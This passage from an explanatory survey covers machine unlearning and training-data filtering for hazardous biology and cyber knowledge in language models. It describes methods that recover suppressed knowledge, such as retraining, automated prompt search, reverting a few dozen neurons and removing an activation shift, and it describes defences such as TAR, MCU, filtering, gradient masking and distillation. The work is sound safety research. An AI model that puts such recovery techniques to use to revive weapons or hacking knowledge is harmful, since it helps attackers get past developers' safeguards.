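where $Y$ is the answer to the question, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U(\theta)$ the weights after it. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They choose facts where knowing some doesn't help the model guess the others, make the model unlearn all of them, and randomly split them into two groups, $T$ and $V$. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$.

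Suppose $T$ contains the year of a treaty and $V$ the year of an earthquake. The earthquake's year can't be inferred from the treaty's. But if unlearning has only given the model a general tendency to answer questions about dates wrongly, training it on the treaty's year can undo that tendency, so that it also gives the earthquake's year correctly. A model that had lost both years would learn the treaty's year from this training but still have to guess the earthquake's.

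The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts: years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, a version of the WMDP benchmark, and invented birthdays. They filtered WMDP because some of its questions draw on the same facts and others test skills. Each experiment used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The researchers presented the facts as plain sentences for unlearning and as multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing.

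The tests covered RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain term, and training on false answers. Each method ran at a strength that reduced accuracy on the retained material by no more than 5 percent. For all knowledge from the model's original training, retraining the unlearned model on $T$ brought its accuracy on $V$ back to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same retraining.

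That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because random guessing would score 25 percent. If the original model scores 60 percent and the recovered one 53, the ratio is 88 percent, but a model that knew nothing would still have a ratio of 42 percent. Measured from the level of guessing, the recovered model has regained 28 of 35 points, or 80 percent, which is still most of the knowledge.

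Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the historical dates until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep had dropped to 25 percent, but retraining still restored a high score on the unlearned dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore can't be the main reason these methods leave knowledge behind.

### Invented birthdays and a deliberate hiding place

The results differed for the birthdays, which the model had learned in a late round of fine-tuning rather than in its original training. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35 percent. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn them may therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

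A model that had never seen any of the birthdays served as a check on the design. After training on $T$, it reached only 31.2 percent accuracy on $V$, even with the best training settings, so training on $T$ taught it very little about the birthdays in $V$.

In a harder experiment, the researchers built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays while holding the second half of its layers fixed, so the facts had to be stored in the first half. Then they held the first half fixed and trained the second half to suppress some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82 percent on the rest. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays back to 83 percent.

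A method could still pass this test without removing anything. If it suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, undoing one suppression might leave the others in place. The test also doesn't work for skills such as writing code, because nobody can divide them into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others. Much of what makes a model useful for hacking is skill of this kind.

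### Scoring the text of an answer

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the computer security questions in WMDP to look for leftover knowledge in models that other researchers had put through unlearning. It concludes that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge, not remove it. The study covered 23 unlearned models and 1,987 questions, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report.

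Shone and Dunlap scored the letters A to D in the usual way, then left the letters out and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. The two scores can differ widely. After unlearning, a model might give each letter a probability of about 0.25 but still give the text of the right answer ten times the probability of any other.

Some of the models scored close to 25 percent when choosing answers by letter, as they would if they were guessing. In 14 of the 23 models, however, the text of the right answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

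It makes sense to leave out the questions the original model got wrong, since it had no knowledge of those answers to lose. The result doesn't mean every fact survived in the 14 models. "Most" only means more than half, and a model can sometimes recognise a right answer from general knowledge of computers. Guessing would put the right answer first a quarter of the time.

The other nine models may also still have the knowledge. If hazardous text disrupts a model's activations, as RMU is designed to make it do, a question about hacking may disrupt them too, however the researchers score the answer.

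### Two ways to suppress an answer

To find out how the suppression works, Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons, the units in the model's feed-forward blocks, before and after unlearning. As they explain in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running vector. Researchers can therefore examine both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output.

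Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. In one, text about computer security triggers a disturbance that spoils the model's later computations. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input. According to 新智元, the methods with the most convincing letter scores work this way. That is less surprising for RMU and its forerunner CUT, which are designed to disturb activations in this way.

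An experiment with CUT and another method, K-FADE, shows that a small change may be enough to restore such a model's old answers. Unlearning had shifted the models' activations on security questions in one common direction. When the researchers removed only that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72 to 84 percent of questions, up from 32 to 47 percent. If those figures refer to the same questions as before, these models were not among the 14. In that case, a low score on the text of answers would not prove removal any better than a low score on letters.

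The other mechanism acts near the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and tamper-resistant training (TAR) all appear to work this way. The model seems to have the right answer about halfway through its layers, but later layers lower that answer's probability. Much of this reduction comes from a group of neurons that were already active on every kind of text before unlearning. Unlearning made their activations 3 to 50 times stronger, and up to hundreds of times stronger with TAR. Because these neurons respond to all text, their stronger activations may also help explain why NPO damages a model's writing on unrelated subjects.

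Each of these models has about 460,000 neurons. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state was enough to make some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

In the companion study, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to delete a fact, for 15 of the 18 facts tested. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to have held the answers to many different questions. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez, a plausible guess based on its remaining knowledge.

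The same work suggests why actually removing knowledge would also damage unrelated knowledge. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to output "John" both when a question concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Disabling that neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools could also make the model worse at questions about the Bible.

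### Questioning a model about invented authors

A third approach varies the questions without changing the model's weights or activations. *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test by Microsoft Research. Standard tests had suggested that the models had forgotten the information, but different questions and strategic prompts brought it back.

The technical account appears to be *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). The researchers taught a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the facts about the invented authors in the TOFU dataset, then used six methods to make it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 percent of those facts. A second language model wrote and repeatedly refined prompts to draw out the unlearned facts, and a third judged how much the replies revealed. Only the judge and the tested model had been trained on the invented authors.

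eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3 percent of tests. The prompts themselves are unlikely to have supplied the facts, since the model writing them had no answers to pass on.

Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove facts added by late fine-tuning more thoroughly than facts from original training. If a method fails to remove fine-tuned facts, there is little reason to expect it to remove that earlier knowledge.

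The figure may not apply to other models or topics, because it comes from one model with 3 billion parameters and from invented authors, who are easier to unlearn than virology. Persistent questioning would also draw some correct guesses from a model never trained on these authors, for instance about a writer's nationality or genre. Only that model's rate of correct answers would show how much of the recovery is luck.

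### When a test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that tests of this kind can add information to a model and then count it as knowledge the model had retained. One of their examples is a 2024 study in which Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the biology knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

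Researchers used the TOFU dataset to test the objection to retraining. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before the dataset existed, and turned the facts about the dataset's 200 fictitious authors into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. After they fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it also did significantly better on the questions left out of training. Phi-1.5 had never been trained on the facts behind those questions, so the questions must share patterns that help a model pick the right option without having learned the fact, perhaps in how the right and wrong answers are worded. A researcher who retrained an unlearned model on the same data could mistake this improvement for recovered knowledge.

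Their argument about prompts uses a calculation. One of the recovery tests they criticise adds the same 100 tokens, chosen by an automated search, to every question. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the added text can carry at most

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Specifying the right answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so specifying the right answers to 55 percent of 1,300 questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. In principle, the added text could contain all the answers that the test supposedly found in the model.

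This shows only that the text had enough room for the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have picked up the answers to the other 1,290 unless the model still knew them. To support the argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to search for a prompt that worked well on that model. The same prompt raised the score of an ordinary copy of Llama, without the extra training, from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They take this as evidence that a prompt can carry knowledge into a model. But the ordinary copy had not unlearned anything, so the prompt may have helped it make better use of what it already knew.

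Their other objection concerns the form of the answer. The automated prompts brought an unlearned model's score to 53.9 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters, but only to 26.3 percent when it had to write the answer. Retraining also tended to restore the original accuracy on letters, but not when they ranked the answers by the probability of their text, especially for NPO. They score each answer $a$ to a question $q$ by its average log-probability per token,

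$$\frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q)$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

Shone and Dunlap found the opposite pattern: knowledge showed up in the text of answers after it had disappeared from the letters. Either score can evidently miss knowledge that the other detects. Results can differ again when the model writes out its answer. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues searched for short additions to each question that would produce the right answer. When the model had to write the answer out, this was harder after RMU but easier after NPO than with the original model.

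They recommend that researchers limit how much information a test can add to the model, report that limit, and score the same knowledge in several formats. If a little harmless retraining restores a dangerous ability, the source of the information hardly matters to the risk. But if the retraining has only taught the model to spot right answers by their wording, its score rises without making it more useful to an attacker.

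### How far the objection reaches

The first objection largely doesn't apply to Deeb and Roger's design. They ran the kind of check that Feng and colleagues want, using birthdays that a model had never seen, and found very little new learning. No such check exists for the historical dates or the WMDP questions, because Llama had already been trained on that material, so patterns in the questions could account for part of the recovery. To explain all of it, though, the patterns would have to be nearly as useful as knowing the facts. The second objection is stronger. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions for both retraining and testing, so their results show that a model can pick out the right answer again, but they don't show that it could explain a procedure.

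Shone and Dunlap's scores for the text of answers are the hardest to explain as a product of the test itself. They involve no retraining and no specially chosen prompt, so the model relies on its existing weights. Removing one shared direction from the activations is also unlikely to supply answers, because the same change applies to every question, whatever the right answer is. Returning neurons to their earlier state does restore something from the original model, but probably too little to account for many facts. The study's weakness is that ranking four ready-made answers is much easier than producing one.

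The Microsoft test measures written replies, which is closer to real use, and the model that wrote the prompts had no access to the facts. But the test uses the dataset in which Feng and colleagues found hidden patterns, and a judge that knows the answers could pass on hints if its scores guided the next round of prompts. Doshi and Stickland retrained on unrelated data, which could hardly have taught a model biology but might have improved how the model answered questions.

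### Training a model to withstand retraining

Since relearning is the main threat to unlearning in open-weight models, some researchers try to make unlearning survive it. TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this during training by repeatedly simulating an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusting the weights so that the attack recovers less of the unlearned knowledge.

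TAR protects only against the kinds of attack included in its simulation. Deeb and Roger point out that TAR's developers had already shown that it was vulnerable to a common form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. Shone and Dunlap's results place TAR among the methods that suppress an answer near the output, which may explain this vulnerability. If the knowledge is still in the earlier layers, the defence has to block every way of recovering it.

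RepNoise instead adds noise to the activations that harmful text produces, so that later training has less to build on. Deeb and Roger tested a model that its developers had provided. They tried many more training settings than they had used for the other methods, and eventually matched the accuracy they got by fine-tuning the original model. This still counts as a failure of the defence, because an attacker needs only one setting that works.

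### Aiming at the less common directions

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why relearning is so easy. They recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the forget set and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. They argue that these directions carry what related texts have in common, such as their topic, while the many minor directions carry details specific to one passage.

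Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change there. It reversed much less of the change in the minor ones. Their approximate formula for the share that relearning reverses in direction $k$ is

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variation along that direction, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. Take a retraining run for which $cT = 1$. In a direction with a variation of 4, relearning reverses 98 percent of the change. In one with a variation of 0.04, it reverses 4 percent, and getting to 98 would take 100 times as many steps. The derivation assumes that the weights change only a little and that the attacker's data resembles the forget set.

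Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by subtracting the average activation and the most dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training mainly changes the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original directions. They also combined it with CIR, a 2025 method that filters the common directions out of each weight update.

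The table shows the results of applying Deeb and Roger's test to computer security questions. The test retrains a model on 80 percent of the facts and then tests it on the others. The original model scored 57.6 percent on these questions and 65.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Method | MMLU | Security questions after unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
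| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The best combination is far better than RMU. With it, the model's accuracy after retraining is less than seven points above guessing, and the model keeps almost all of its general knowledge. On biology, accuracy rose from 22.8 percent after unlearning to 26.4 percent after retraining, compared with a rise from 26.7 to 49.8 percent for RMU.

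Most of the reduction with MLP Breaking came from CIR, which lowered the score after retraining from 55.8 to 37.2 before MCU lowered it to 31.6. Added to RMU alone, MCU lowered the score after retraining by 0.7 points and also lowered MMLU.

Xiao and colleagues also emphasise the gap between scores before and after retraining. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but about half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining. Without MCU, the model scored 20.2 percent after unlearning, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Scores below 25 percent can occur by chance or because a model still recognises right answers and avoids them.

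The evidence supports the explanation fairly well. Subtracting the same number of random or middling directions instead of the dominant ones left a security score of about 37 percent after retraining, no better than without MCU. The number of directions also matters, since subtracting only two on biology left a score of 36.7 percent after retraining, worse than the 29.7 percent that CIR achieved without MCU. Adding MCU to the combination of MLP Breaking and CIR also narrowed the gap on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

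These experiments mainly concern retraining. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks and quantization for later work. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely, can also revive unlearned knowledge. The scores also depend on how hard the attacker tries, as the RepNoise result showed. A model that resists today's retraining may still contain the knowledge it was supposed to lose, unlike a model that was never trained on it.

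## Keeping hazardous text out of a language model's training

Retraining works so well on unlearned models because most of the knowledge is still in them. A developer can try to avoid this by filtering the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology. They trained a series of language models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters each, more than three times the size of the models in other open studies of filtering at the time.

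### A filter in two stages

The filter must process hundreds of millions of documents, so it begins with a keyword search, which takes little compute. The researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, leaving 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, go straight into the training data.

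The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier estimates how likely a document is to contain hazardous knowledge, and the program discards it if the estimate is above a threshold. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the main model.

For some of the models, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. They separately filtered the text for a shorter final phase, which was more specialised.

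A model can score 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the list of options and scored each answer by the probability of its text. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both tests. The last column of the table averages four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

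| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords only, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models do little better than guessing. They score about ten points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because general knowledge is enough to rule out some options. The unfiltered model hadn't learned much, because the researchers had only enough computing power to train it until it passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP questions. The filtered models' higher general scores come mostly from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so they are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

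### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's collection of 24,453 biothreat papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces.

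The researchers point out that 300 million tokens isn't much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. They expect collecting the text to be harder, and think it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned the model and also gave it the abstract.

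The researchers hoped to strengthen the filter by adding false information about biothreats to the training data. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous biology, possibly because even false biology texts taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

Filtering looked much weaker in a later study, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi removed documents from a collection of educational web pages, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20 percent of its tokens. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered collection needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning on medical research papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

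That is about 3,000 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two studies measured recovery differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next word. Their unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so a little training on research papers could let the filtered model catch up by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. Still, the result shows that "resistance to retraining" can mean very different things depending on what counts as recovery.

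Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering by taking one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent damages a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps can repair the damage. The model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the figure only to 150,000. However, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text the model had been trained on, and the ascent steps did some further damage to its knowledge of ordinary biology.

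### Filter errors and lost science

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set that included ordinary web pages, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The keyword list contains terms like "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the search would flag a paper on organ transplants that used both. The classifier is meant to keep such papers in the training data, and its threshold determines how many it keeps.

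The general scores in the table are a poor measure of this loss. The researchers tested ordinary biology separately, but left out virology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous questions. Virology was one of the subjects in which RMU reduced performance most, and filtering probably reduces it too.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar difficulties with Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. On artificial test documents, the most accurate detector was a large language model that followed written rules. But when the researchers used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data answered dangerous questions slightly more accurately than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training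 documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

The smaller classifier worked better alone. It reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on the other tests. This removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Stricter filtering mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining restored the knowledge.

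Filters lose so much science partly because they keep or discard whole documents. Models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. To catch every short hazardous passage, a filter must also discard a lot of harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead replaced only the medical words in each document with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's ability in biology less than removing whole documents did.

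Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

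### Training hazardous text into parameters that can be deleted

If a filter misses a hazardous document, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes selective gradient masking, which keeps hazardous text in the training data but controls which parameters it can update. Before training, the developer sets aside a small part of every layer. In one experiment, this was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units. How the model then trains on a text depends on how a classifier has labelled it.

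When the text is labelled hazardous, the whole model helps to predict it, but training changes only the set-aside parameters. If $\theta_h$ stands for these, $\theta_o$ for all the others, $\mathcal{L}$ for the prediction error and $\eta$ for the size of the step, then in its simplest form the update is

$$\theta_h \leftarrow \theta_h - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_h}, \qquad \theta_o \leftarrow \theta_o$$

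When the classifier confidently labels text as safe, the program switches off the set-aside parameters $\theta_h$, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text, including text the classifier can't label confidently, trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets $\theta_h$ to zero, which removes the hazardous knowledge stored there.

This method tolerates some labelling mistakes, even though a hazardous document without a label can change every parameter. By the time the model sees such a document, the labelled examples have made the set-aside parameters good at predicting hazardous text. Those parameters respond strongly to the unlabelled document too, so much of what the model learns from it ends up there and is later deleted. Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. With masking turned off, text of the forbidden kind changed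 the set-aside parameters much more than other text did. But the remaining parameters changed by similar amounts for both kinds of text, so the size of the changes can't be the full explanation.

Their first experiment trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden knowledge. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million. The leak was smaller in larger models, although even the largest was tiny. The method also made the model's English somewhat worse.

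The second experiment used real labelling errors. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. These labels are imperfect because an article on medicine or the environment can teach a good deal of biology without being labelled as biology. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking removed more biology than either filter and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. It needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

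They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking resisted retraining seven times as long as RMU, but no longer than the strict filter. Some of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse in general. The researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had cut short to match the masked model's general ability, and the two performed about the same in the later stages of retraining. The main advantage of masking over filtering is therefore that it loses less related knowledge and is less affected by bad labels.

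The effects of both filters lasted hundreds of times longer here than the effect of filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's study, although this model was smaller. The unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of biology text that the test used, so the filtered models could not recover quickly just by practicing an unfamiliar style of writing. This supports the suspicion that style explains much of the quick recovery in Glarou and Jaggi's study.

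### Several versions from one training run

Masking also gives a developer two models for little more compute than one, since the version from before the deletion still contains the dangerous knowledge and could go to vetted researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend this to several subjects by adding a separate module for each. They trained models with up to five billion parameters. The main experiment used 800 million and had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching the four modules on or off gives 16 versions of the model, each of which would need its own training run if the developer used filtering instead.

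The modules did about as well as filtering when the labels were complete, and clearly better when the researchers hid half of them. On the subjects it was supposed to lack, the modular model performed like an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, and the filtered model like one 85 percent of the way through. Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so even the 60 percent figure overstates how much knowledge of the subject remained.

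Roland and colleagues tested retraining with only about 500,000 tokens per subject, far less than a determined attacker could use. They also haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. No method can cleanly separate two subjects that depend on the same knowledge.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filters, masks and modules all require the developer to decide what is hazardous before training. If the developer later adds a hazardous category, or finds that the filter was too strict, it has to retrain the model. For O'Brien and colleagues, training a model took about 120 times as much computation as building and running the filter, and the largest commercial models take far more computation to train than theirs.

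*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the output of an existing one (the teacher). Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models. Lee and colleagues found that if the teacher has been through unlearning, the student picks up the teacher's useful abilities but not the knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

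In their first experiment, the researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model further until its output was almost identical to the English-only model's on text in both languages. Judged by its output, it had unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model's output, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The bilingual model's original weights must have retained something that did not show in its output.

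In practice, nobody has a perfectly ignorant model to imitate, so the researchers used unlearned models as teachers. The student sees ordinary training text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, by minimising

$$\sum_{x} p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{p_{\text{student}}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over all possible tokens. Knowledge that has no effect on the teacher's probabilities has no effect on this sum either, so nothing pushes the student to acquire it. In some cases, the students relearned the forbidden ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. But the student copies any forbidden knowledge that still shows in the teacher's output, and any damage as well. In a test on arithmetic, where the aim was to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a poor teacher, and the student was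 less resistant than those with better teachers.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They mix each weight with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how much of the old weight is kept and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage slows relearning but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, because only the unlearning step uses them.

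Those figures come from small models and from abilities that are fairly easy to separate, such as Korean and English. The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge in Google's Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed relearning on WMDP, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model was originally trained on. A company with the original data could do much better, and if it planned to distil the model anyway, adding an unlearning step would add very little expense.

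### What developers say they do

By August 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filter worked. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

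OpenAI has published the most about filtering the training data of a released model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed some CBRN data before training these two open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI reused the filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The company then fine-tuned the larger model as a skilled and well-funded attacker might. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" level of biological and chemical risk. That is reassuring about the model, but it doesn't show how much the filters contributed, because the model might have stayed below that level without them.

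Meta is less specific about its 2026 model Muse Spark. It says its protections start with filtering the training data, and it credits the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to the combination of filtering, later safety training and system-level safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judges the remaining risk acceptable. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a general-purpose training dataset. xAI relies on training the model to refuse, a reminder of the safety policy in every prompt, and filters on user input.

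The clearest measurement from a developer is still the drop from 33.7 to 30.8 percent that Chen and colleagues found in an experiment. They do not say whether Anthropic used the filter for a released version of its model Claude. No major developer appears to have reported using unlearning to remove weapons knowledge from a released model.

The companies' strongest models still have a great deal of biological knowledge, whatever the companies filter out of the training data. OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering" of the training data for GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests of one version with OpenAI's separate biological content filters turned off. On three of four benchmarks of biological knowledge, that version scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested. Some of that knowledge makes the model useful to biologists.

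## Leaving nudity and children out of image training data

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, almost three years before *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on biology. The company had trained this public image model from scratch on pictures filtered to remove sexual content. Users complained, and on 7 December the company released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter.

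### A strict threshold and a loose one

Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. LAION, the group that made the collection, also supplies a classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a picture is pornographic. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold for version 2.0 as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. The filter discards a picture that scores 0.3, even though that picture is probably not pornographic.

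The filter removed many images of people along with the pornography, presumably because its classifier was more likely to flag harmless pictures of people than pictures of buildings. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Pictures of architecture and landscapes had improved.

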